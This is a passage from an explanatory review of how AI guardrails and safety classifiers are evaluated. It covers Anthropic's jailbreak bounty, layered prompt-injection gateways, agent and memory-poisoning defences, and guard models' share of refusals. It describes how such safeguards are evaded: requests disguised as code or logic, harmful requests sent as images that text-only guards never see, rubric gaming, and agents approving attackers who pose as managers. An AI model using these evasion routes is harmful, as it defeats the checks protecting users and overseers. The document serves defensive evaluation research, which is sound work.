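Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They had access to the guarded model through Anthropic's API, and they received eight target questions about weapons and some practice questions with the grading criteria. The largest possible reward was $35,000.

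Language models graded the submitted answers. A model without safeguards first answered each question, and its answers were turned into a rubric listing the key information. A grader then compared each submitted answer with the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

"No universal jailbreak" therefore means that no single attack got passing answers to all eight questions. Attacks could still partly succeed. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to six or seven questions. An attack that got answers to five wouldn't count even as high-risk, and neither would one that got answers to all eight with slightly less than half the detail. Someone could also combine several partial attacks, using each for the questions it works on.

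Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority of target queries". The attack that testers found worked on six of eight queries, so it arguably meets this definition, though it fails the stricter test behind the paper's headline claim.

The team makes a weaker claim about the two-stage cascade, that no attack in the bounty got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. An attack could still have drawn answers to all eight in half the detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that version, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty's failure to find any is poor evidence that none exist.

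The grading adds further uncertainty. In the first bounty, many of the best-scoring reports exploited the rubric. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that covered many rubric items. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were far less useful than their scores suggest. Graders can also miss real successes. In the public demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that fixing this would have changed 0.26% of all results.

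### What a comparison of versions can isolate

The vulnerability counts are small enough that chance could explain the differences between systems. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version, whereas the older design's rate would have produced 3.7 on average. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur about 15% of the time. The corresponding figure for the exchange classifier is about 25%.

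Pooling the three newer versions, which all read the whole exchange, gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. This calculation treats each find as independent, which overstates the evidence if one skilled tester found several. The counts are too small to rank the newer versions against one another. At the cascade's rate, testers of the final version would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities, hardly more than the one they did find.

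Cunningham and colleagues also report that the fastest find took 30 hours for the final version, longer than for any other. But the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if all are equally difficult.

Several conditions changed along with the classifiers:

- The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions guarded Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. The team thinks this matters little. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty, refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.
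- Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their rubrics. The new questions may have been harder or easier, and the extra material probably helped the attackers.
- Anthropic also raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions counts as high-risk, so paying less for it could reduce the number of reports without making the system any safer.
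- The testers gained experience. One Anthropic bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, began with researchers from an earlier one. Experienced attackers would make a newer version look weaker than it is.

The count of attempts depends on how often the classifier refuses, because the team included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This threshold was meant to leave out people who were using the free access for something else.

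Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix the comparison. They also distinguish red teaming as measurement from red teaming as an existence proof, where one successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness. Anthropic's programme worked well as an existence proof, since attacks on the older design led directly to the exchange classifier. As a measurement, it supports the claim that the newer versions as a group are probably harder to break, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. The replayed attacks are better for isolating the effect of a change because they stay the same, as they would in a formal ablation, but nobody adapted them to the new component.

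### Refusals on production traffic

Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% by running the classifiers on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, without blocking anything.

Real traffic is valuable here because small test sets can't measure such low rates. Alfano and colleagues ran one monitor on 3,217 harmless coding sessions and it flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate still extended to 0.12%, more than twice Anthropic's figure.

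Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the measurements don't support a drop that large. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones, in a much larger body of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it, but it took far less compute to run, so the extra refusals may still be a good trade.

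The average refusal rate over all traffic can also be much lower than the rate for particular topics. If 1% of queries were about biology and chemistry and accounted for all the refusals, the classifiers would refuse 5% of them. These shares are hypothetical, but Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisations and security practices, which helps professionals who would otherwise be refused repeatedly.

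The rate also depends on how cautious the developer is. For Claude Fable 5, a later model, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block more borderline requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced an update that reduced how often biology questions caused a switch to a less capable model by about 85%. The 0.05% figure comes from one system in one month, so it is a poor guide to what users of newer models experience.

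### What outsiders can check

Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, paid the testers and graded their answers. It also had a commercial interest in a good result. However, its researchers published the number of vulnerabilities for each version, the changes to the rewards, and the fact that experts had broken the cascade, all of which weaken the headline claim.

Cunningham and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Readers can check the paper's arithmetic and reasoning, but they can't rerun the experiment without the target questions, the rubrics, the successful attacks and the earlier versions of the system. Anthropic has good reason to withhold much of this, since a working attack or a checklist for a weapons question could do harm. Outsiders can attack the version now on sale, but without an unguarded model for comparison, they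 may struggle to tell how much useful detail an answer contains.

Government testers have had much better access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. UK AISI confirms that it received tools and details that are not public. These testers found universal jailbreaks of earlier versions, and one of their discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

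In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met the standard of its bounty.

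## What switching off one layer of a gateway shows

Anthropic changed several things at once between its bounties, so it was unclear from the results which change made the system harder to break. Ablation avoids this problem by changing one component at a time. This is simple with a single filter, but many guardrails have several layers, and removing one can change what happens to the inputs it would have handled.

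### Adding, removing and isolating layers

Testers usually add layers one at a time, remove one from the complete system, or run one alone. The same layer can score very differently depending on the test. Suppose two filters each stop the same 80 of 100 attacks when run alone. If the tester removes either one from the pair, the system still stops 80, because the other filter catches the same attacks. If the tester adds them one at a time, the first raises the total by 80 and the second adds nothing.

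NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* is an early example of adding layers. It covers scans of a sample chatbot that used NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails, and the company first released such scans around December 2023. Garak, an open-source program that runs collections of known attacks, tested the chatbot four times. The first run had no protection. The second added general instructions to the prompt, the third added rules that refuse unwanted topics, and the fourth added a language model that checks inputs and answers. For four of the twelve attack collections, the table gives the share of attacks that failed.

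| Attack collection | No protection | Instructions added | Topic rules added | Moderation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malicious text strings | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Completing offensive text | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

Once the instructions were in place, later layers could add at most 2.7 points of protection against the malicious strings. If moderation had come first, it might have accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the instructions also lowered protection against completing offensive text by 23 points, and adding moderation lowered protection against role-play by nearly nine. A check that only blocks more text should not let more attacks succeed, so the second drop may come from random variation in the model's answers. NVIDIA did not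 test whether the layers also blocked legitimate requests, so part of the improvement could come from the chatbot refusing more requests of every kind.

An early layer may stop every attack before it reaches a later one. *MutMem* (2026) tests defences for the stored memories of AI agents. In the baseline, the agent selected planted text for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer, which checks a signed label on each memory, removed all the planted text. A later layer, which withholds suspicious memories, therefore had nothing to withhold, and the paper gives no estimate of how well it works.

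Testing every combination of components avoids the problem of order. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) does this for an Oracle guardrail with three components. Agent checks use a language model to look for injected instructions and for tool calls the user did not intend. Fixed rules limit which agents can communicate and in what format. Role checks use a language model to judge whether a message fits the sender's and receiver's jobs. The table gives the attack success rate over six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Terra running the agents.

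| Other components switched on | Without agent checks | With agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 7.8% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% | 7.7% |
| Role checks | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Fixed rules and role checks | 22.0% | 4.8% |

Alone, the role checks lowered the rate by 5.4 points, or 20%. Added to the agent checks, they lowered it by only 2.7 points, but that was 35% of the remaining successes. Their contribution was therefore smaller in points but larger as a percentage, so it is safer to report all eight rates than one figure per component. The fixed rules never changed the rate by more than 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

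The averages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The OverThink benchmark supplied 35% of the attacks, and Kachuee and colleagues set up no fixed rules or role checks for it, so only the agent checks could help. The ranking reversed on ACIArena, where malicious instructions spread from agent to agent. Agent checks alone lowered the attack success rate from 24.0% to 23.8%, while role checks alone halved it to 12.0%.

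MAS-Guard runs its checks in parallel and applies the strictest verdict. Switching one off doesn't change the message the others receive. In a cascade, where each layer determines what reaches the next, a tester who switches one off must also decide how to handle the inputs it would have received.

### A cascade with 100 doubtful inputs

In a hypothetical cascade, the first layer blocks obvious attacks, allows obviously harmless inputs and sends 100 doubtful ones to a second layer. Of these, 98 are attacks and two are harmless. The second layer classifies all 100 correctly, and a tester then switches it off.

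| Second layer | Attacks let through | Harmless inputs blocked | Detections credited to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 0 | – |
| Off, doubtful inputs allowed | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Off, doubtful inputs blocked | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Engineers call the first way of switching off the layer "failing open" and the second "failing closed". Both are reasonable, and a paper could report either as the result of removing the layer. The layer is credited with 98 detections under the first and none under the second because of the rule for unresolved inputs, not because of the layer's own decisions.

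This layer can also do little to improve accuracy on this traffic. A program that always answered "attack" would classify 98 of the 100 inputs correctly, so even a perfect classifier would add only two correct decisions. A classifier that is correct on 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless inputs would let through about five attacks while allowing the two harmless inputs, so it would make more mistakes than that program.

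### The BARBICAN gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found this problem in a working system. Their research group developed BARBICAN, a gateway that checks the traffic between a language model and its tools for prompt injections. Pattern rules handle the obvious cases. A second layer scores each input by comparing it with typical attacks. If the score falls between two thresholds, the input goes to a small classifier called the arbitrator. BARBICAN blocks by default, so a doubtful input reaches the tools only if a release rule lets it through.

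The researchers ran BARBICAN on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and recorded what every layer did with each one. The complete gateway caught 80.7% of the attacks and blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, 96.8% of them attacks. The arbitrator judged 1,342 of them harmless, but the release rules let only 12 through, so the gateway blocked the other 1,330.

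They then tested the arbitrator in four ways, all of which researchers report as "ablation":

- **Deletion** switches the layer off. It measures what the system loses when the layer disappears, along with the routing and rules that exist because of it.
- **Substitution** leaves the layer in place but replaces all its verdicts with one constant answer, "attack" or "harmless". It measures how much the verdicts matter.
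- **Repair** corrects a fault in the layer, to find out whether the system improves when the layer does.
- **Transplant** puts a different, stronger classifier in the layer's place, to find out whether any better component would help there.

| Test of the arbitrator | Decisions changed out of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Deletion, doubtful inputs treated as attacks | 12 |
| Deletion, doubtful inputs left unresolved | 135 |
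| Deletion, doubtful inputs allowed | 674 |
| Substitution, always "attack" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "harmless" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The three deletions differ by a factor of 56. Allowing the 7,453 doubtful inputs released only 686, because a later step blocked the other 6,767 again. Twelve of the 686 had already got through before, so 674 decisions changed. The gateway caught 673 fewer attacks, and an ordinary ablation table would show all 673 as the arbitrator's contribution.

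The result is very different under BARBICAN's own fallback, which treats each doubtful input as an attack when the arbitrator is unavailable. Deleting the arbitrator then changed 12 decisions and improved all of them, so the gateway did slightly better without the arbitrator's judgement.

### The most a layer can change

Replacing the layer's output with a fixed answer avoids this ambiguity, because the layer still returns an answer and every other rule works as before. The gateway released none of the doubtful inputs when the arbitrator always answered "attack" and 152 when it always answered "harmless". It blocked the other 7,301 in both cases, so no classifier in that position could change more than 152 decisions.

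The limit on improvement can be lower still. Let h be the number of harmless inputs that a "harmless" verdict can release, and a the number of attacks it can release. Compared with always answering "attack", a classifier gains one correct decision for each harmless input it releases and loses one for each attack it releases. So

largest gain over always answering "attack" = h

largest gain over the better of the two constant answers = min(h, a)

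In the invented cascade, h is 2 and a is 98, while in BARBICAN h is 0 and a is 152. BARBICAN's arbitrator received 237 harmless inputs, but the release rules blocked all of them regardless of its verdict, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have done better than a program that always answers "attack".

The argument assumes that the release rules use only the classifier's verdict, not its confidence, that the layer doesn't affect inputs that never reach it, and that no decision influences later ones. BARBICAN breaks the last assumption because one of its rules tracks each user's reputation, but this changed at most one decision in the tests of the arbitrator.

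### Why better classifiers barely helped

A wrong setting in the arbitrator's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, put markers for unknown text between the words. Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUROC from 0.392, which is worse than guessing, to 0.855, but the gateway then caught 41 fewer attacks.

The repaired arbitrator returned "harmless" 2,747 times, about twice as often as before. It was a much better classifier, but nearly all its inputs were attacks, so 93% of those results were wrong. The release rules let through 53 attacks instead of 12.

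Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş next replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's PromptGuard. Its AUROC on the doubtful inputs was 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original. It correctly classified 202 inputs as harmless, but the gateway released none of them. Only 16 decisions changed, few enough to be due to chance.

The same classifier had far more effect in the second layer, where its scores determine which inputs count as doubtful. There it changed 1,015 decisions, raised the share of attacks caught to 81.3% and lowered the false-positive rate to 3.7%. With Prompt Guard 2 in both layers, however, the share caught fell to 75.9%, although neither change had done harm on its own. The new scores triggered a release rule that had never applied in the original system, and the rule let inputs through 735 times.

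A developer could remove the arbitrator and block every doubtful input. On this benchmark, that would save computation and catch 12 more attacks without blocking any more harmless inputs. Alternatively, the developer could loosen the release rules so that a good arbitrator can release harmless inputs, though it might also release attacks. Fixing the classifier without changing the rules would not bring the benefits of either option.

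### How far the result extends

The benchmark favours BARBICAN. The project's generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and five of the gateway's rules target patterns in its output. Deleting those five rules reduced detections by 937, a larger drop than any deletion of the arbitrator caused. In an ablation on such data, a component can look effective because it matches the test prompts.

On a separate set of 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless inputs, the BARBICAN gateway caught only 31.2% of attacks and blocked 18.0% of harmless inputs. Prompt Guard 2 on its own caught 78.2% and blocked 16.9%. No ablation of BARBICAN's layers would have revealed this difference, because finding it requires comparing the gateway with a simpler alternative.

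The separate set also helps to explain the arbitrator's lack of influence. Only 44% of the doubtful inputs in that set were attacks, so a good classifier could have cleared many harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 of them harmless, but the gateway still blocked them all. Strict release rules can therefore make a layer useless even when it receives a balanced mix of attacks and harmless inputs.

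To check whether other cascades behave this way, the researchers simulated one from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 came first and sent doubtful inputs to a small version of Llama Guard 3. At the settings they chose, 48% of the doubtful inputs were attacks, and a "harmless" verdict could release 1,231 harmless ones. The second classifier was useful here, making 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant answers.

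They then moved the thresholds to vary the mix of inputs reaching the second classifier. When at least 97% of those inputs were attacks, no classifier could have added more than 80 correct decisions per 3,000 inputs. A good classifier, with its threshold reset for that mix, added 31 to 52. With their ordinary thresholds and the loosest release rule, both of the stronger classifiers made several hundred fewer correct decisions than a constant answer would have.

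How much the arbitrator contributes depends on what reaches it and what it can release. Its contribution is tiny in BARBICAN and can be tiny in other cascades, but not in all of them. The evidence for the favourable case is weaker, because balanced mixes arose only when the simulation included prompts from the project's generator. The same researchers also built both systems, and the simulation is not a deployed product.

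The researchers found one independent example in the code of SafeHarness, another team's defence for AI agents. SafeHarness runs a language model only on inputs that have already matched a pattern rule, and it flags an input if either the rule or the model flags it. Every input that reaches the model is therefore already flagged, and the model's output cannot change that. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may still protect the agent, but the researchers did not test this.

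### What 19 evaluations left out

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed how 19 layered defences against prompt injection were evaluated, including their own earlier gateway. Sixteen of the evaluations removed components or tested them in isolation. Five tried another model in one of the layers, but none replaced a layer's output with a constant verdict. Only one fully described what happened to a layer's inputs after the layer was switched off.

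None of the papers reported the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that reached a later layer, so readers cannot calculate how much that layer could have contributed. The omission matters most for the seven defences in which a later layer receives only inputs that an earlier one flagged or classed as doubtful. Where every layer receives all the traffic, the mix in the benchmark already gives much of the missing information. The sample is too small, and part of the search too informal, to estimate how common the omission is across the field.

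The researchers propose three rules for reporting an ablation:

- Give the share of attacks among the inputs that reach the layer, the number of inputs that its "harmless" verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless.
- State whether switching the layer off allowed its inputs, blocked them or sent them elsewhere, and which of the system's outcomes count as a block. BARBICAN has an outcome called "limited allow". Counting it as a block removes nearly all of the arbitrator's effect.
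- Next to each deletion, report one run in which the layer always answers "attack" and one in which it always answers "harmless". If a stronger classifier exists, try it in that position too.

The constant answers add only two runs and can also catch faults that ordinary monitoring misses. The researchers turned them into an automatic check for software updates and deliberately introduced faults into the simulated cascade. In one fault, the release rule stopped working, so "harmless" verdicts had no effect. The check caught this fault at all 42 settings tested. Comparing the system's decisions with those of the previous version caught it at 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy caught it at none, because the classifier had not changed. For faults in the classifier, monitoring its accuracy worked better than the new check.

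### When layers affect one another

Even a careful test of one layer shows only how it performs alongside the other layers that were switched on. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes such combinations easy to test in a simulated nuclear control room. Five AI agents run the plant while an attacker sends them messages, for example by posing as a manager. An attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function, such as core cooling, so no judge has to grade any text.

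The simulation has ten optional guardrail layers, including a check on who sent a message, a second approval for important actions and a lock on safety alarms. A tester can also switch on a safety advisor, an agent that reviews the team's decisions. The table gives the share of attack sessions that succeeded when the plant started in normal operation. The same model ran all the agents, including the advisor.

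| Protection | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Advisor only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Ten layers only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Advisor and ten layers | 1.4% | 43.1% |

If the two protections' separate effects added up, the combined rates would be 12.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and 28.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The actual rate was far lower for GPT-5.4 mini and far higher for Claude. With Claude, each protection appears to help by 4.9 points when tested alone, but to do harm by 9.8 points when tested by removing it from the complete system.

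Lee and colleagues found a partial explanation in the recorded messages. The advisor running on Claude approved many requests from attackers who falsely claimed authority, while the one running on GPT-5.4 mini rejected the same kind of request. The advisor therefore behaves differently with each model, although the simulation's code is identical.

These rates are uncertain because each comes from only 72 sessions, so 1.4% is a single success. The combined rates differ from the sums of the separate effects by 11 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for Claude, but the 95% margins of error on those differences are about 17 and 22 points, even assuming all sessions were independent. In a second scenario, which began with a coolant leak, Claude's combined rate was close to the sum. The team also used only one random seed and warns against relying on the largest differences. The experiment is stronger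 evidence that testing protections separately could mislead than that these particular protections conflict.

The experiment also cannot show which of the ten layers matter, because the team tested only with all ten on or all ten off. Ten layers give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, but some are impossible because certain layers depend on another and the simulation will not start without it. Removing a layer that others need means removing those too, so the result again covers more than one component. Testing with no layers on, each layer alone and every pair would take at most 56 combinations, but would miss effects that appear only when three or more layers are on.

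With three layers, a complete test needs only eight on/off combinations. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports results for all eight on a system that answers questions about UK building rules and had false documents planted in its library. One layer filters out text from unregistered documents, another checks the relationships in the system's knowledge graph, and a third checks answers against their cited sources. The layers affected one another so strongly that even all eight results did not show how much each contributed.

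In He's configuration, the document filter did not measurably reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by as much as 74 points. These combinations all met He's target for a low attack success rate, so the answer check would have looked effective if the thesis had reported only that rate.

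## How many refusals come from the guardrail itself

Ablation can measure what one layer contributes to a guardrail, but the target model can also refuse requests. Researchers usually report one result for the guarded system and credit all of it to the guardrail. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SelfGrader, separated the two contributions. They found that the same guard model could account for none of a system's refusals, just under half or nearly all, depending on what text the guard received.

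### Counting blocks and refusals

The main test used WildGuard as an input filter that answers blocked prompts with a fixed refusal message. The target model may still refuse the prompts that pass. So

guardrail's share of refusals = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

In one test, the team disguised 100 harmful requests from HarmBench as unfinished program code and sent them to InternVL3-8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images. The guardrail WildGuard blocked 28 of them, and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72. The guardrail therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%.

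The two counts can't overlap, because the model never receives a prompt that the guardrail has blocked. The calculation also needs no new attacks. Evaluators know the exact wording of the guardrail's refusal message, so they can search the stored answers for it and have a judge label the rest. The match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would also pick up some of the model's own refusals.

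The count of 28 guardrail blocks is exact, but the count of 34 model refusals depends on the judge. A separate judge also labelled 13 of those 34 responses harmful, because the model declined and then partly helped. Without those 13, the guardrail's share rises from 45% to 28 / (28 + 21), or 57%. Zhang and colleagues describe WildGuard as the minority contributor, but in this test that holds only if partial help counts as refusal. With only 62 refusals in total, the 95% confidence interval for the 45% share runs from about 33% to 57%.

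### Three settings with different shares

The team repeated the test on a second open-weight model, Pixtral-12B, and with a second disguise that rewrites requests as formal logic. They also varied what WildGuard received, and used 100 prompts for each combination.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed harmless sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
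| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Attacks succeeded 25% to 48% of the time in the second setting and 1% in the third. Both settings used the same guard, but someone who saw only those rates would probably conclude that the guard in the third setting was better at detecting attacks.

However, the requests also differed between settings. They were plain in the images, but the attacker disguised them in the other two settings. When the team sent the plain requests as ordinary text, WildGuard blocked all 100, so its share was 100%. A very high share is therefore realistic against attackers who type a harmful request openly. But in deployment, the guard can't read the plain request if the attacker sends only a disguised one.

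In a second round of data collection, WildGuard accounted for 40% to 46% of refusals when requests were disguised and 99% when the same requests were written plainly, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. The exact percentages apply only to WildGuard, two fairly small models and two disguises. The team didn't adapt either disguise to WildGuard, and an attacker who did might lower its share further.

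### Guards that never receive the request

In the image setting, the text part of every message was the same sentence, which asked the model to answer the question in the picture. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, so they received that sentence 100 times. A third guard, GuardReasoner-VL, reads both text and images.

A guard that blocks no harmful images might be misclassifying them or not receiving them. To investigate, the team repeated the test with two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one chosen to resemble harmful requests. The table shows how many of 100 requests each guard blocked.

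| Guard | Request sent as | Harmful | Harmless but similar to harmful | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

With text, both text-only guards blocked far more harmful requests than ordinary harmless ones. With images, each allowed all 300 requests, so its verdict didn't depend on their content. Neither guard can take an image as input, and the test software removed the image before calling them. The results alone wouldn't prove that the guards received nothing, because an extremely lenient image classifier would also allow every request.

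The two problems need different solutions. Training WildGuard on more harmful text wouldn't help it detect requests it never receives. A developer would need a guard that reads images, or a program that extracts the text from images first, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

GuardReasoner-VL allowed 89 of the 100 ordinary harmless images, so it can distinguish them from harmful ones, but many products couldn't tolerate its 11% false-positive rate.

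### How test software supplies the plain request

A deployed guardrail receives only what the attacker sends. It could include a program that tries to decode disguised requests, but then a test should include that program's mistakes. A test that gives the guardrail the undisguised request assumes that decoding always works.

Test software has the plain request because the judge needs it to decide whether an answer fulfils the attacker's goal. Some code has only one field for the prompt, which is enough when the user's message and the underlying request are the same text. Once a tester disguises the request, the two differ, and the tester can easily pass the plain one to the defence by mistake. The test still runs normally and the attack success rate falls, but the defence's recorded settings don't show which text it received.

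Zhang and colleagues traced this problem to the original code of ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, and then examined code from other projects. MM-SafetyBench, a widely used benchmark, stores the plain request next to the text the attacker sends, without marking which is which. Another project stores the plain request but never uses it. A third keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, which the team recommends. The team found no published results inflated by this mistake, and the only confirmed example comes from their own tests. The audit therefore shows that the error could easily happen, but not that it is common.

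### A benefit that shrank from 63 points to 3

That example involves ECSO, which acts only when a message includes an image. The target model first answers normally, and ECSO then prompts the same model to check whether its answer is harmful. If the result is yes, ECSO prompts the model to describe the image and then answer again using the description in place of the image.

The team kept the disguised request in the text and attached an unrelated image, which was enough to switch ECSO on. With the code disguise, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 68% of the time without the image and 5% with it, a drop of 63 percentage points. But ECSO's later steps had received the plain request, and when they received the disguised one, the drop was 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 13 points to a rise of 7.

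The team had collected the two sets of results on different days, and the model might have changed in between, so they repeated both tests in a single round. The drop with the plain request was within three points of the original. The drop with the disguised request was 11 points instead of 3, and still not statistically significant. The original 3-point figure is therefore imprecise, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared with the disguised request both times.

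ECSO kept a significant benefit of 15 to 27 points in three of the seven combinations of model and disguise. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did slightly better when the request was disguised, with a drop of 27 points compared with 24 when it was not.

To find out why the plain request helped, the team supplied it to one step of ECSO at a time on the two open-weight models. They had predicted that it would matter most when the model checked its own answer for harm, but it made no detectable difference there. Supplying it only to the final step, where the model answers again, cut the attack success rate by 18 and 26 points in the two tests with the code disguise. The rate fell because the model was answering a different and more openly harmful question than the one the attacker had sent, not because ECSO had become better at detecting attacks.

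The size of the error also depends on how a defence uses the text. The next table compares three defences against a baseline of no defence, for both open-weight models and both disguises. SemanticSmooth rewords the prompt in several ways and chooses among the resulting answers by vote.

| Defence | Drop in attack success, given the plain request | Drop in attack success, given the request as sent |
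|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 points | 9 to 20 points |
| ECSO | 8 to 38 points | −4 to 7 points |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 points | 4 to 58 points |

SemanticSmooth used the plain request only to choose among answers that the model had already written, so its results barely changed. Its ranges are wide because it stopped nearly all attacks disguised as code but few that used formal logic.

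### Refusals produced and harm prevented

The guardrail's share shows what fraction of the refusals came from the guardrail, but not what would have happened without it. Finding that out requires running the same attacks on the unguarded model. In the first example, WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but the attack success rate fell only from 57% to 48%, so most of the blocked requests probably wouldn't have led to harmful answers anyway. The nine-point drop was also small enough to be due to chance.

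The tests with plain requests show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Target model | Guard | Request sent as | Guardrail's share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | WildGuard | image | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | text | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| InternVL3-8B | WildGuard | text | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | WildGuard | image | 0% | 60% | 59% |
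| Pixtral-12B | Llama Guard 3 | text | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | WildGuard | text | 100% | 45% | 0% |

A system can be fairly safe even if its guard blocks nothing. WildGuard blocked none of the images sent to InternVL3, yet only 7% of attacks succeeded, because the model itself refused 91 of the 100 requests. A guard can also produce most of the refusals and prevent no measurable harm. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the text requests to InternVL3 without changing the attack success rate. On Pixtral, which refuses far less, the same 81 blocks prevented a lot of harm. Developers can use a guard's share of refusals to check whether it is blocking anything, but they need the attack success rate without the guard to decide whether it is worth running.

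Without testing the unguarded model, evaluators can credit a safeguard for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked Vicuna with no safeguard and then with each of seven. A program that improves its prompts over many rounds succeeded 74% of the time on the unguarded model. A guard model cut this to 3%, and a defence similar to SmoothLLM cut it to 65%. The rates for the other five were too close to 74% to show any benefit. The guard model's benefit also depended on the attack. A second method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time.

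### Testing guards on requests the model would answer

If an input filter leaves unblocked prompts unchanged, its benefit depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of requests that get a harmful answer from the unguarded model, and r the share of those requests that the guard blocks. Then

drop in attack success rate = a × r

A guard's overall detection rate can be high while r is low, if it mostly catches requests that the model would refuse.

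Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested Google's Gemma 4 31B with 647 harmful requests, each worded bluntly, directly and indirectly. He sent each version eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. The softer versions could still draw harmful answers. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 297 got at least one answer that two automated graders both rated harmful for the original request.

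He then ran four guard models on the same requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. About 80 of its catches were therefore requests that Gemma refused anyway, and 14 could have prevented an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught the two groups at the most similar rates, 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

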